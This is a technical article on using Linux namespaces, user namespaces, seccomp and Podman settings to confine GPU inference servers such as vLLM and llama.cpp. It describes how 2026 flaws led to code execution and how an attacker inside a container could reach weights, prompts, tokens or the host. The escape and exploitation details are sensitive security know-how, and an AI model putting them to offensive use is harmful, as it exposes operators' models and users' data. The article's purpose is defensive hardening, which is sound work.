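# Isolating AI inference servers with Linux mount, PID and network namespaces

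## Inference servers, full compromise and Linux namespaces

An inference server is a program that loads a trained AI model's weights onto processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and computes replies to requests. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them has, for most purposes, a copy of the model. On Linux, operators usually run the inference server in a container, which is a group of processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Much of this restriction comes from namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of system resource. A mount namespace covers the files that the processes can name, a PID namespace covers the other processes that they can see and signal, and a network namespace covers their network interfaces, routes, firewall rules and ports.

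Operators use namespaces partly for convenience (two programs can each listen on the same port number without a clash) and partly for security. That security is not fully tested until an attacker is running code inside the server. How much the namespaces then limit the damage depends a good deal on what the server consists of and what it holds.

### The parts of an inference server

vLLM is an open-source inference server for large language models. Its developers have written down both its internal structure and its security assumptions, which makes it a convenient example.

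According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the server runs as several processes. The API server process, which is the front end, answers HTTP requests, turns text into tokens (the numbered word fragments a model works on), loads any images, audio or video the client sends, and streams the reply back. Every prompt and reply passes through it in readable form.

Behind the front end, the engine core process runs the scheduler, which picks the requests that the GPUs work on in each step. It also manages the KV (key-value) cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the reply. The engine core works on tokens, which an attacker can convert back to text with the model's tokenizer.

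Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads weights, runs the model and manages that GPU's memory. Large models do not fit on one GPU. In one vLLM example, a model with 405 billion parameters takes roughly 810 GB and is split across 16 GPUs, each loading about 50 GB. An attacker who could read only one of those GPUs would get a sixteenth of the model. However, each worker reads its share from the model's files, and the complete set is normally in storage the server can open.

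A typical server with four GPUs has six processes: one front end, one engine core and four workers. A server running four copies of a model side by side on eight GPUs has 17. The processes exchange messages over sockets, using the ZeroMQ library. The developers say they divided the server this way for throughput and separation of concerns, and they do not present the division as a security boundary.

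vLLM's *Security* describes all traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment as insecure by default. Part of that traffic goes through PyTorch's distributed-computing functions, which send messages unencrypted, include no authorization protocol and accept connections from anywhere. Even on a single machine, one of these functions can open a port on every network interface. The server's API key, a password that clients send with their requests, protects only some of its web addresses. At least one unprotected address gives access to the same inference functions as the protected ones, and another updates the model's weights. vLLM therefore recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the server. A reverse proxy is a type of gateway, a separate program that authenticates clients and passes their requests to the inference server. A gateway doesn't stop a malicious request from a client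 with a valid login unless it also inspects the request's contents.

### What the server holds

The model weights are in GPU memory and usually also in files. The front end keeps users' prompts and replies in memory while it handles them. If several tenants (customers who share a service or a machine) use one server, an attacker inside it can watch all their traffic.

Cached intermediate results, such as the KV cache, are easier to overlook. The KV cache starts in GPU memory, but operators often want to keep it longer because many requests begin with the same text. LMCache is open-source software that does this. According to its *Overview*, a separate cache server copies the KV cache from the GPU into main memory and can also move it to persistent storage. One cache server can serve all the copies of vLLM on a machine. Data derived from users' prompts then outlives the request and sits in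 a process that several inference servers share.

An attacker who compromises the server may also obtain credentials. Some model publishers release weights only to approved accounts. For such models, LMCache's *Deployment Guide* has the operator put an access token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, in an environment variable of the vLLM container. An attacker running code in the server process can read its environment variables, including the token. Cloud machines also commonly have a metadata service, which gives the machine's credentials to anyone who can reach its address from inside the machine. vLLM warns that a client who supplies an image URL can point the server at this service, unless the operator restricts the domains from which the server fetches media. An attacker running code inside the server can try the address directly.

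### Full compromise and control of the host

In a full compromise, the attacker can run any code with all the rights of the inference server's processes, but does not yet have rights over the host, which is the machine and operating system on which the server and its neighbours run. The attacker can open every file the server could open, read the server's memory, use its GPUs and send data wherever the network allows. Data leaving the server or the data centre is called egress, and an attacker needs it to steal weights or prompts.

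An attacker who goes further and gains control of the host can read any container's files and memory, stop any process and change the rules that confine the rest. A container escape is a move from inside a container to the host or into other containers. The blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or disrupt after compromising one component. If the isolation holds, the blast radius of a full compromise ends short of the host, and most of the argument about namespaces is about where it ends.

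Many flaws give an attacker less than full compromise. For example, a bug in vLLM before version 0.30.0 let a single malformed request crash the engine in some deployments that use LMCache. The crash interrupts the service but doesn't let the attacker run code or read data.

### Three ways in from 2026

Three flaws that researchers published in 2026 suggest that full compromise is a fairly ordinary starting assumption. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known software flaw.

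CVE-2026-22778 allows a stranger to run code on a vLLM server by sending it malformed media. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected. The attack combines two errors. The first is that when a client sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message unedited, including a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict them, and by NVD's figures this leak cut the attacker's search from 4 billion guesses to about eight. The second error is a memory overflow in a JPEG2000 image decoder, which is part of the media libraries that vLLM uses, not vLLM's own code.

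GitLab's advisory database adds that only deployments serving a video model are affected. It also notes that a default vLLM installation has no authentication, and that turning on the API key does not stop the attack because one of the endpoints the key doesn't cover accepts the same input. The front end loads media, so the attacker's code would most likely start there, where prompts are readable. Version 0.14.1 fixed the combined flaw but not all of the leak. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), a database entry from July, records that the developers had missed one of the server's interfaces, which still leaked memory addresses. The entry rates the remaining leak as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10.

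CVE-2026-4944 can let a malicious model repository run code on the server. Some model repositories contain program code as well as weights, and vLLM has a setting that decides whether to run it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, vLLM's files for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, fixed this setting to "on", even when an operator had explicitly turned it off. Red Hat lists its AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI as affected when they load a model from either family. The attack requires someone to load a malicious repository, so it is less direct than a malicious image from a stranger, but following the manual did not protect operators from it. The code would probably start next to the weights, because workers are the processes that load and run models.

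NVD lists another flaw in vLLM before 0.22.0 that attackers can also exploit through a malicious model repository. The developers had written a safety check as an "assert" statement, which Python skips when it runs in optimized mode.

The security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in LMCache, on 7 October 2026 (The Hacker News, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely*, 2026). It affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and the release candidates for 0.5.6 when the cache runs as a separate server. That server had a socket that required no login, and it unpacked one type of message with pickle, a Python data format that can carry code and run it during unpacking. The server did this before checking what the message was. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 applies to servers that listen on an address other machines can reach. By default, the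 server listened only on the local machine, but LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, listened on every interface.

The Hacker News reported that no fixed version existed, but this is now out of date. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a 16 October entry in a vulnerability aggregator, lists 0.5.6 as the fixed version. In the project's documentation, LMCache's *Request Transport*, the developers also report a fix. They state that the server rejects the old pickle messages and that this closes the path. They also describe two remaining gaps: authentication stays off until the operator sets keys, and the keys do not encrypt the traffic.

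An attacker who used this third flaw would have taken over the cache server, not the inference server. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the cache server holds intermediate results from every copy of vLLM it serves and keeps a connection to every GPU on the machine. On the official images, it also ran as root, the administrator account. A machine-written analysis from OffSeq concludes that this can lead to "full system compromise", but an attacker with root inside a container would still have to get past the container's other restrictions to control the host.

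This evidence doesn't establish how often attackers have used these flaws. The Hacker News notes that JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to find out whether someone had already attacked their server, and recorded intrusions are separate evidence. But even operators who have installed all the fixes have little reason to think these flaws will be the last. The mistakes are of familiar kinds (an error message that reveals too much, an ignored setting, a socket that doesn't verify its callers), and one of the fixes was incomplete, so it seems prudent to plan for another flaw.

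### The kernel's restrictions and the words for them

Mount, PID and network namespaces can give processes on the same machine different views of files, process IDs and ports. User namespaces map user identities, so a process can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. Without a user namespace, root in a container has the same identity as root on the host, and other restrictions have to limit what it can do.

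The kernel uses control groups to cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group may use. These limits keep a hostile or broken server from starving other processes on the machine, but they don't hide any part of the system from it.

Linux divides the root user's powers into capabilities, which it can grant or remove separately. One capability allows a process to reconfigure the network, and another allows it to mount file systems and do many other things. A process can therefore run as root and still lack most of root's usual powers.

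A seccomp filter is a list of the system calls that a process may make. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as a request to open a file. A short list gives an attacker fewer places in the kernel to probe for mistakes.

A container is a group of processes started together on the host's kernel with their own namespaces, control group and file system image. The kernel has no single setting that creates a container. A program such as Docker assembles one from these parts, and the operator can leave some out. For example, the basic Docker commands in LMCache's *Deployment Guide* start both vLLM and the cache server directly on the host's network, without separate network namespaces. Knowing that a server runs in a container is therefore not enough to determine which namespaces an attacker would have to deal with.

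In Kubernetes the unit is the pod, one or more containers that are placed together and share a network namespace. Confusingly, Kubernetes also uses the word "namespace" for an administrative label that groups pods and other objects. Administrators can attach permissions and quotas to this label, but it creates no boundary in the kernel. For example, the first step in the same LMCache guide creates a Kubernetes namespace called "multi-process", and the second starts a cache server under that label with the option that puts the pod on the host's network. The pod then belongs to a Kubernetes namespace but has no network namespace of its own. From here on, "namespace" alone means the kernel feature.

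Suppose an attacker has fully compromised an inference server that has its own mount, PID and network namespaces. The possible losses include the server's weights, users' prompts and replies, cached results and credentials, as well as the files, processes and network services of the host and its neighbours. Which of these losses do the three namespaces prevent?

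## What mount, PID and network namespaces guarantee by design

Mount, PID and network namespaces protect files, processes and network interfaces by hiding them from the isolated process. A process opens a file by its path, stops another process by its PID, and sends data through an interface in its network configuration. If that path, PID or interface doesn't exist in the process's namespaces, the request fails, even when the process runs as root. Namespaces don't block access to files and connections the process already has open, or to anything the operator deliberately makes visible to it.

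Most of the rules below come from the Linux man-pages project, which maintains the reference manual for the kernel's programming interfaces. Its overview page, *namespaces(7)*, lists eight types of namespace. Four are the mount, PID, network and user namespaces. The other four cover the host name, some older channels for communication between processes, the control-group directory and two of the system's clocks.

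### Where the three types came from

Kernel developers added the three types between 2002 and 2009, and security was only one of their reasons.

The mount namespace came first. Viro (2001), in *[PATCH][CFT] per-process namespaces for Linux*, offered a patch that gave processes separate views of the file tree, an idea from the experimental operating system Plan 9. Viro called it a "very early beta" that had run for about 12 hours without problems. Linux added mount namespaces in version 2.4.19, in 2002. The flag for creating one is still CLONE_NEWNS, short for "new namespace". Kerrisk (2013), in *Namespaces in operation, part 1*, explains that nobody at the time seems to have expected other kinds.

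The case for other kinds of namespace came largely from supercomputing. In *Multiple Instances of the Global Linux Namespaces*, a paper for the 2006 Linux Symposium, Biederman wanted to move a running job from one machine in a cluster to another. Restoring the job was harder than saving it, because it needed to keep its old process IDs, and other processes on the new machine might already have them. Giving each job its own table of process IDs would prevent this conflict.

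Biederman also wanted better jails for risky programs. An attacker who took over a web browser in such a jail could only browse the web and draw in a window. The paper's design goal was to let a program fully control its own namespace without being able to escape from it. Biederman estimated that the changes needed would touch between 7% and 15% of the core kernel's code.

Linux 2.6.24 introduced PID namespaces. *PID namespaces in the 2.6.24 kernel* (Emelyanov and Kolyshkin, 2007) presented them mainly as a requirement for moving containers between hosts. Work on network namespaces began in the same version and was largely complete by about 2.6.29. User namespaces took longest, from 2.6.23 to 3.8 in early 2013.

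### Mount namespaces

A mount attaches a file system, such as a disk partition, to a directory. Each mount namespace has its own list of mounts, and a path leads only to files on the mounts in that list.

According to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new mount namespace starts with a copy of its creator's list of mounts. Without further preparation, a server started in the new namespace can open every file it could have opened without one. Which files are hidden from the server depends on what the launcher (Docker, for example) does after creating the namespace.

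The launcher first has to stop the two namespaces' mount lists from affecting each other. In the original design, later mounts in one namespace had no effect on the other, so an administrator who inserted an optical disk had to mount it separately in every namespace. Linux 2.6.15 therefore added a way to pass mount events between namespaces automatically. A "shared" mount sends and receives these events, a "slave" mount only receives them, and a "private" mount does neither.

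The kernel usually makes mounts private by default, but systemd, the program that starts most modern Linux systems, makes them all shared at boot. If a launcher calls the kernel directly and leaves this setting unchanged, a disk that the host mounts later can appear inside the container, and a mount made inside the container can appear on the host. The unshare command, the standard command-line tool for creating namespaces, has switched all mounts back to private since util-linux 2.27. Other launchers have to do this themselves.

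"Private" refers only to mount events. If the same directory is mounted in two namespaces, changes made to its files in one are visible in the other.

The launcher then builds the container's file tree. It can use a bind mount, which makes an existing file or directory appear at a second path, to bring in selected parts of the host, such as the directory that holds the model weights. Finally it has to remove the rest of the host's tree. The example program in Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)* does so in these steps:

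1. It creates a child process in a new mount namespace and makes all the mounts there private. The pivot_root call in step 3 fails if certain mounts are still shared.
2. It bind-mounts the directory with the container's files onto itself, because the kernel accepts only a mount point as a new root.
3. It calls pivot_root. The container's directory becomes the root of the tree, and the old root moves to a subdirectory, /oldrootfs.
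4. It changes its working directory to the new root.
5. It detaches the old root and deletes the empty subdirectory.
6. It starts the program that is to run in the container.

The whole host tree is available under /oldrootfs until step 5, after which no path leads to it. The older chroot call is weaker because it only changes the directory from which a process looks up paths. The host's mounts stay on the mount list, and a process with root privileges can escape the new root directory and reach them.

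Even after pivot_root, a process can still use files it already has open. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. Later reads and writes use the descriptor without looking up the path again, so they work even if the path no longer exists. Step 5 allows for this by using a "lazy" unmount, an option from Viro's 2001 patch that removes the file system from the tree at once but finishes the unmount only when nothing is using it.

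Descriptors also stay open when a process starts another program, unless they are marked to close at that point. So if a launcher opens a host file and doesn't close it, the server can use that file, and so can any attacker who later takes over the server. An open directory is riskier than an open file because a process can look up paths relative to it, including ".." for the parent directory, and may be able to reach the rest of the host's directory tree.

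A launcher can also make a mount read-only. This suits model weights, since an inference server normally has no reason to change them. A read-only mount prevents tampering through that mount but doesn't prevent copying. Another process with a writable mount of the same files can still alter the weights.

An attacker can undo the read-only setting if they hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the capability that covers mounting, in the user namespace that owns the mount namespace. If the container has no user namespace of its own, the owner is the host's initial user namespace, and root with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can remount the weights as writable. With access to the device file for the host's disk, such an attacker could also mount the disk again inside the container and recover everything that pivot_root removed.

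A separate user namespace closes this gap. If a new mount namespace and the one it was copied from belong to different user namespaces, the kernel treats the new one as less privileged and locks the read-only flags it inherited. In the manual's demonstration, a process running as root inside such a namespace tries to make a read-only directory writable and gets a "permission denied" error. The kernel also turns inherited shared mounts into slave mounts, and refuses to remove single mounts that may be hiding something. If the host has hidden its password file by mounting an empty device over it, root inside the namespace can't unmount the device. It can mount something else on top, but the file stays hidden.

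### PID namespaces

PID namespaces form a tree, up to 32 levels deep, with the host's at the top. According to the Linux man page *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process has a separate PID in its own namespace and in each namespace above it. The six processes of a vLLM server might have PIDs 1 to 6 inside their container and PIDs in the tens of thousands on the host.

A process can see only the processes in its own PID namespace and in the namespaces below it. Seeing a process means being able to use its PID in system calls, for instance to send it a signal or change its priority. In a demonstration in UT Austin's lecture slides *Sandbox mechanics*, a root shell in a new PID namespace tries to kill process 4242 on the host and gets the error "No such process". A process also can't move to a higher namespace later, because the kernel fixes its PID namespace when it creates the process.

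A PID namespace therefore shields the host and other containers from the inference server, but not the server from programs running directly on the host. A monitoring agent on the host, for example, can see all of the server's processes.

The first process in a new PID namespace gets number 1. It adopts processes whose parents have ended, and if it ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace. Processes inside the namespace, including privileged ones, can send it only signals it has a handler for. Signals that kill or freeze a process always work when sent from a namespace above. An administrator who discovers an intrusion can therefore kill process 1 from the host to end everything the attacker started in that namespace, including programs detached to run in the background.

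A PID namespace does not hide the host's processes if the launcher leaves the host's /proc in place. /proc is a virtual directory in which the kernel publishes information about running processes, with one numbered subdirectory for each. A /proc mount shows every reader the processes that are visible to whoever mounted it. An attacker inside the new namespace therefore can't signal the host's processes, but can list them and read whatever file permissions allow. The remedy is to mount a fresh /proc from inside the new namespace, as Emelyanov and Kolyshkin recommended in 2007. The launcher also needs a new mount namespace so that the fresh /proc doesn't cover the host's own.

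Operators sometimes put two programs in the same PID namespace on purpose, for example an inference server and a helper that collects its logs. Each program then appears in the other's /proc. A process's subdirectory there includes:

- the environment variables it started with, which may include access tokens
- its memory
- its open files
- a link to the root of its file tree

Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes a debugging call that also lets a program examine and change another process's memory and registers. The kernel generally allows this between processes that run as the same user if the target has no capabilities the caller lacks, though some systems restrict debugging further. Containers often run every process as the same user, frequently root, so these permission checks may block few attempts.

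An attacker can use the link to the root of the file tree to bypass a mount namespace. Suppose the log collector has its own mount namespace without the weights directory. An attacker in the collector who is permitted to follow the server's root link can still read the weights through it. Two programs that share a PID namespace and a user identity are therefore poorly separated, even if each has its own mount namespace. The parts of a single vLLM server are poorly separated for the same reason, so an attacker in the front end can try to read the memory of the engine core and the workers.

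### Network namespaces

Unlike a new mount namespace, which starts as a full copy, a new network namespace starts almost empty. In the UT Austin slides, a new one contains only the loopback interface, which a machine uses to send traffic to itself, and that interface is switched off. A server in this state can't send anything over a network.

Each network namespace has its own loopback interface. Many services listen only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, on the assumption that outsiders can't reach it. In a separate network namespace, that address leads back to the namespace itself, so an attacker in the inference server can't use it to reach such services on the host. This would have been a barrier on a machine running the vulnerable LMCache cache server in its default setting, but not if both programs used the host's network, as in LMCache's basic Docker commands.

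An inference server usually has to receive requests, so the launcher gives it a network connection. A common method is a veth pair, two virtual interfaces linked so that data sent into one comes out of the other. The launcher puts one interface in the server's network namespace and keeps the other in the host's. It gives the server's interface an address and a route, then sets up the host to pass traffic between the other interface and the physical network.

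From this point on, the network namespace guarantees much less. The attacker can reach every address that the host's routing and firewall rules allow, potentially including other machines in the data centre and the cloud's metadata service. These rules should be on the host's side of the pair, because an attacker with the capability to configure the network could remove any rules inside the namespace.

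The launcher could instead move a physical network card into the namespace. According to the Linux man page *network_namespaces(7)*, a card can be in only one network namespace at a time, so the host could no longer use it. Biederman advised caution about giving untrusted processes real network devices, because flaws in the hardware or its driver could weaken the isolation.

Network capabilities gained inside a namespace don't apply outside it. In a comment under LWN's *Namespaces in operation, part 2* (2013), the kernel developer Serge Hallyn explained that a user who becomes root in new user and network namespaces can perform root's network operations only on interfaces that they create there or that a privileged process outside passes in. Interfaces they create have no connection to the outer network.

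Programs on the same machine can use Unix sockets to exchange data without going through network interfaces. According to Linux man-pages' *unix(7)*, a Unix socket can have a file system path as its name. Linux also offers "abstract" sockets, whose names exist only in a kernel table. Each network namespace has its own table, which confines abstract sockets to that namespace. This is their only real protection, since file permissions have no effect on them, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual.

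By contrast, a process connects to a Unix socket that has a path by looking up that path as it would any other file's. Whether it can connect therefore depends on the mount namespace and the file permissions, not on the network namespace. The best-known example is the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. If an operator bind-mounts this socket into a container, an attacker in that container can start new containers with access to the host, even if the first container has no network interface.

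In Biederman's design, every socket belongs to exactly one network namespace, and the kernel applies that namespace's rules to each packet the socket sends, regardless of which process holds the socket. If a launcher opens a socket on the host's network and then starts the server in an empty network namespace, that socket still works on the host's network.

In some designs, the launcher deliberately opens the one socket on which the server receives requests, passes it to the server, and gives the server no network interfaces. However, an inherited socket can allow more than the operator intended. An unconnected UDP socket, for example, can send packets to any address that the original network can reach. A Unix socket can also carry descriptors for files and network connections, so a process outside the namespaces can pass new ones to the server at any time, deliberately or by mistake.

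### User namespaces and the argument over them

For a user namespace, the operator maps user IDs with lines of three numbers: the first ID inside the namespace, the first ID outside, and how many IDs to map. The line "0 1000 1" maps user 0 (root) inside to user 1000 outside. When a process opens a file, the kernel converts the process's user ID to the host ID before checking permissions, so a process that is root inside has only user 1000's access to the host's files.

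Every mount, PID or network namespace belongs permanently to the user namespace its creator was in when creating it. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a capability in a user namespace applies only to resources that belong to that user namespace. Root in a container with its own user namespace can rearrange the container's mounts or set its host name. It can't change the system's date, load code into the kernel, create device files or mount a disk, because these operations require privileges in the host's initial user namespace.

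The argument for user namespaces is that they deny the container real root privileges, so an attacker who gets past the mount namespace through some mistake has only an ordinary user's privileges on the host. User namespaces also strengthen the mount namespace by locking its read-only flags.

Since Linux 3.8, an unprivileged process has been able to create a user namespace and, inside it, all the other types. Kerrisk points out that this lets ordinary programs use features that were once limited to root. For example, a browser can build its own jail without help from a program running as root.

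According to the manual, this should be safe. Developers had reserved many features for root because ordinary users could have used them to confuse set-user-ID programs, which run as root no matter who starts them. Inside a user namespace, confusing such a program gains the user nothing, because no process there can obtain more privilege than the namespace's own root has.

The counterargument is that this reasoning depends on the kernel's code being correct, and user namespaces expose much more of that code. Before Linux 3.8, only root could call the functions that mount file systems or set firewall rules, so a flaw in them was of limited use to an attacker, who needed to be root to reach it. Now any process that can create a user namespace can call many of these functions, and a flaw could give it control of the kernel. The amount of exposed code has also grown. Root in a user namespace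 has been able to mount /proc since Linux 3.8, the bpf file system since 4.4, and overlayfs, which many containers use to combine layers of files, since 5.11.

Kerrisk warned in 2013 that the changes were "subtle and wide ranging" and might contain undiscovered security problems. The manual now describes two such problems, both in the rules themselves.

A file can give a group fewer rights than everybody else, which effectively bans the group's members. This worked because ordinary users couldn't leave a group. But a user could create a user namespace, become root inside it, drop the group and open the file. Linux 3.19 prevented this by making unprivileged users give up the ability to change groups in the namespace before they could map its group IDs.

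The second problem allowed a root process to attach privileges to program files even if it lacked the capability to do so. The process could create a user namespace in which root inside was the same as root outside, gain the capability there, and make a program file whose privileges also applied outside. Linux 5.12 fixed this. These cases count against the claim that nobody can gain extra privilege through a user namespace, at least for kernels of that time.

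An inference server gets the benefits of user namespaces when its launcher puts it in one. Much of the risk comes from letting code inside the server create more of them, which an inference server doesn't normally need to do. An operator can keep the benefits and avoid that risk by using a seccomp filter to refuse the system calls involved. The kernel also limits how many namespaces each user may create, and a process can't evade those limits by nesting user namespaces.

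Some risk remains even then, because a process that is root in the server's user namespace starts with every capability there and can use them to call the same mounting and network functions. It would be safer for the operator to remove those capabilities too, or to run the server as an ordinary user inside the namespace. With these precautions, the case for giving the server a user namespace looks stronger than the case against.

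### What the rules leave out

System calls from inside the inference server run in the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a serious enough kernel flaw can defeat every namespace at once. The UT Austin slides call this the residual risk and recommend a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, when that risk is too high.

Linux has no device namespace. Biederman's 2006 paper included one in its list of ten proposed namespaces, but concluded that ordinary programs could manage devices by controlling which device files a container receives. An inference server that uses a GPU needs the GPU's device files in its mount namespace to communicate with a driver in the host's kernel. A mount namespace can leave those files out, but once they are included, it doesn't limit which requests the server can send to the driver.

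Namespaces don't limit resource use either. A program that endlessly starts copies of itself in a new PID namespace still uses up the host's memory and processor time unless a control group stops it. In the UT Austin slides' example, a system for grading students' programs limits each job to 1 GiB of memory, one processor and 128 processes. An inference server would need far higher limits.

The operator also gives the server some access on purpose. The UT Austin slides advise treating every mount and socket as a grant of power. For example, a mounted home directory grants access to the tokens and keys in it, and an internet connection grants the ability to send data out. An inference server needs such grants to work, and an attacker who has fully compromised it gets all of them, however well the launcher has set up the three namespaces. In principle, the namespaces can therefore protect the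 files, processes and local services of the host and its neighbours, but not the server's own weights, its users' prompts or its credentials.

According to the manual, no path leads from the container to the host's files if the kernel behaves as described and the launcher carries out every step. The manual is more useful for identifying bad configurations. For example, the rule about /proc is enough to show, without an experiment, that a new PID namespace with the host's /proc leaks information.

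A manual can't show that the kernel follows the rules it describes, and its description can be wrong. The source of Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces* (2016) includes a notice that the page may be incorrect or out of date. For many years, the page on pivot_root said that the call "may or may not" change the root directory of other processes. Someone wrote this before the call was finished, but its behaviour had been consistent from the first version. That mistake only made readers more careful than necessary, but another might make them less careful than they need to be.

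The rules also change between kernel versions. Before Linux 3.18, a process couldn't delete a directory that was a mount point in another namespace. Developers dropped this restriction, partly because ordinary users could exploit it to block updates to files. Now a process with permission to delete the directory in its own namespace can do so, which also removes the mount in the other namespace.

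An administrator can check whether the launcher placed the inference server in separate namespaces. Each process has links under /proc, one for each of its namespaces, and two processes share a namespace if the corresponding links resolve to the same device and inode numbers. If the server's network link matches that of the host's process 1, the server is on the host's network, even if its configuration file seems to give it a separate one.

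## Configuring the namespaces for a GPU inference server

The launcher decides what each namespace contains, and this should depend on what the server needs. For example, a model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each has about 60 GB of weights, which fit in the memory of one large GPU. Running the server on one GPU in one machine removes most of the usual reasons to give it wider access.

*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes such a deployment at the French security company Synacktiv. The company wanted to use confidential data with a model, so its main goal was to prevent egress. It chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a GPU with 96 GB of memory, which left room for four separate KV caches of 126,000 tokens each. The inference server was llama.cpp, an open-source program with few dependencies. It ran in a container started by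 Podman, which is similar to Docker and can work without root privileges. Senges expected virtual machines to provide stronger isolation, but judged that they would be slower and harder to manage and upgrade.

The web server nginx acts as the gateway and runs outside the container. It shares one directory with llama.cpp, which creates a Unix socket there for nginx to connect to.

### A launch recipe

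The file below adapts Senges's configuration. It is a "quadlet", from which systemd generates a service that starts the container. Several of the added restrictions come from a hardened Docker command in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, but they work for any container. The sizes are examples for a host with 128 GB of main memory.

```ini
[Container]
Image=ghcr.io/ggml-org/llama.cpp:server-cuda13
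Network=none
AddDevice=nvidia.com/gpu=0
ReadOnly=true
Tmpfs=/tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=1g
Volume=/var/lib/models/gpt-oss-120b:/models:ro
Volume=/var/lib/containers/container01/socks:/run/llama-cpp
Volume=/var/lib/containers/container01/cache:/cache
Environment=CUDA_CACHE_PATH=/cache
UserNS=keep-id
User=1000
Group=1000
DropCapability=all
NoNewPrivileges=true
SeccompProfile=/etc/containers/llama-seccomp.json
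PidsLimit=256
PodmanArgs=--umask=007 --memory=80g --cpus=16
HealthCmd=/usr/bin/test -S /run/llama-cpp/llama-cpp.sock
Exec=--model /models/gpt-oss-120b-mxfp4-00001-of-00003.gguf \
  --ctx-size 504000 --parallel 4 --no-slots \
  --host /run/llama-cpp/llama-cpp.sock

[Service]
ExecStartPre=/usr/bin/rm -f /var/lib/containers/container01/socks/llama-cpp.sock
Restart=on-failure

[Install]
WantedBy=default.target
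```

The configuration needs no line for a mount or PID namespace, because Podman creates both by default and mounts a fresh /proc. `Image` specifies the container's file system image, which includes llama.cpp. `Network=none` creates a network namespace with only a loopback interface. When Senges first tried to start a container, Podman reported that it couldn't find pasta, a program that connects rootless containers to a network. The host doesn't need pasta when `Network=none` is set.

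`AddDevice` gives the container access to the first GPU. `ReadOnly` makes the image's files read-only, and `Tmpfs` adds an in-memory temporary directory, limited to 1 GB, from which nothing can execute. Podman also adds small in-memory directories, such as /run.

The three `Volume` lines are bind mounts. The first provides the weights, read-only. Senges mounted the directory for all models, but one model's directory is enough here. The second provides the directory for the socket. The gateway's user needs write permission on the socket, so the directory should pass its group on to new files, and `--umask=007` lets that group write to them. The third is a writable cache. NVIDIA's driver sometimes compiles GPU code when a program starts, and `CUDA_CACHE_PATH` sets where it stores the results. An attacker can also write to this cache, and whatever they leave there survives a restart. The cache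 should therefore belong to only one server, and the operator should empty it after an intrusion.

`UserNS`, `User` and `Group` determine the server's user and group IDs. The server runs as user 1000 inside the container and, on Senges's machine, as user 101000 outside. It is not root in the container, and on the host it doesn't have the rights of container01, the account that starts Podman. The operator has to give user 101000 write permission on the socket and cache directories.

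`DropCapability=all` removes every capability, and `NoNewPrivileges` stops the server from gaining any by starting a set-user-ID program. `SeccompProfile` names the seccomp filter. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, according to Anthropic, and a custom filter can block more. The list that the inference server mistral.rs publishes in *Sandbox* is a useful model. It blocks calls that mount file systems, change the root directory, create or join namespaces, debug other processes or load kernel modules. An inference server needs none of these. However, `clone`, the call that starts threads, can also create namespaces, so a complete filter has to check its arguments.

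`PidsLimit`, `--memory` and `--cpus` set control-group limits on processes, main memory and processor time, but not on GPU memory. In the `Exec` line, `--model` names the first of three weight files, the next two options divide 504,000 tokens of context into four slots, and `--host` gives llama.cpp a socket path instead of a network address. `--no-slots` turns off a monitoring address that once leaked users' prompts. `HealthCmd` tests whether the socket exists. The remaining lines delete an old socket before each start, restart the server after a crash and start it at boot if the operator has enabled "lingering" for container01, which lets its services run without a login.

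On the other side of the socket, Senges's nginx accepts only 11 combinations of method and path, such as a POST request to /v1/chat/completions. It listens only on the host's loopback address, so users have to log in through SSH to reach it.

A vLLM server can use the same setup with a few changes. According to Red Hat, it can also serve requests on a Unix socket through its `--uds` option. Its engine core and workers communicate through separate sockets, partly over the loopback interface, so that interface has to stay up. vLLM compiles more code than llama.cpp and stores it in `~/.cache/vllm` by default, so that directory becomes the writable cache.

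An operator could build the same namespaces without a container image by using bubblewrap, a small Linux sandboxing program, but would then have to list every library and driver file by hand.

### GPU device files

To find out which device files CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, really needs, Senges disabled the loading of kernel modules and started llama.cpp with only the core NVIDIA module in place. CUDA failed to start. A trace of its system calls showed it trying to load a second module, nvidia-uvm. Once that module was present, llama.cpp found the GPU, and the trace showed CUDA opening three files:

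- /dev/nvidiactl, which lists the GPUs and sets up access to them
- /dev/nvidia0, which controls the first GPU and its memory
- /dev/nvidia-uvm, which manages a shared address space for main memory and GPU memory

The need for nvidia-uvm is surprising, since the model fits entirely in GPU memory and llama.cpp doesn't use the shared address space unless an operator asks for it. Senges found no official explanation, but he guessed from the driver's source code that CUDA relies on the module to handle all its virtual memory. The server in the recipe isn't allowed to load kernel modules, so the host has to load nvidia-uvm at boot.

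Each GPU has its own numbered device file, but nvidiactl and nvidia-uvm serve every GPU on the machine. Leaving out /dev/nvidia1 keeps the server from using the second GPU in the ordinary way, but a flaw in the driver code behind nvidia-uvm could still expose other GPUs' memory. By default, every user on the host can open all these files. Senges restricted each numbered file to the user whose server needed it, and the two shared files to the users running GPU servers. The driver has a setting for these permissions, but it didn't affect nvidia-uvm, so he wrote a systemd service that changes the permissions whenever a device file appears.

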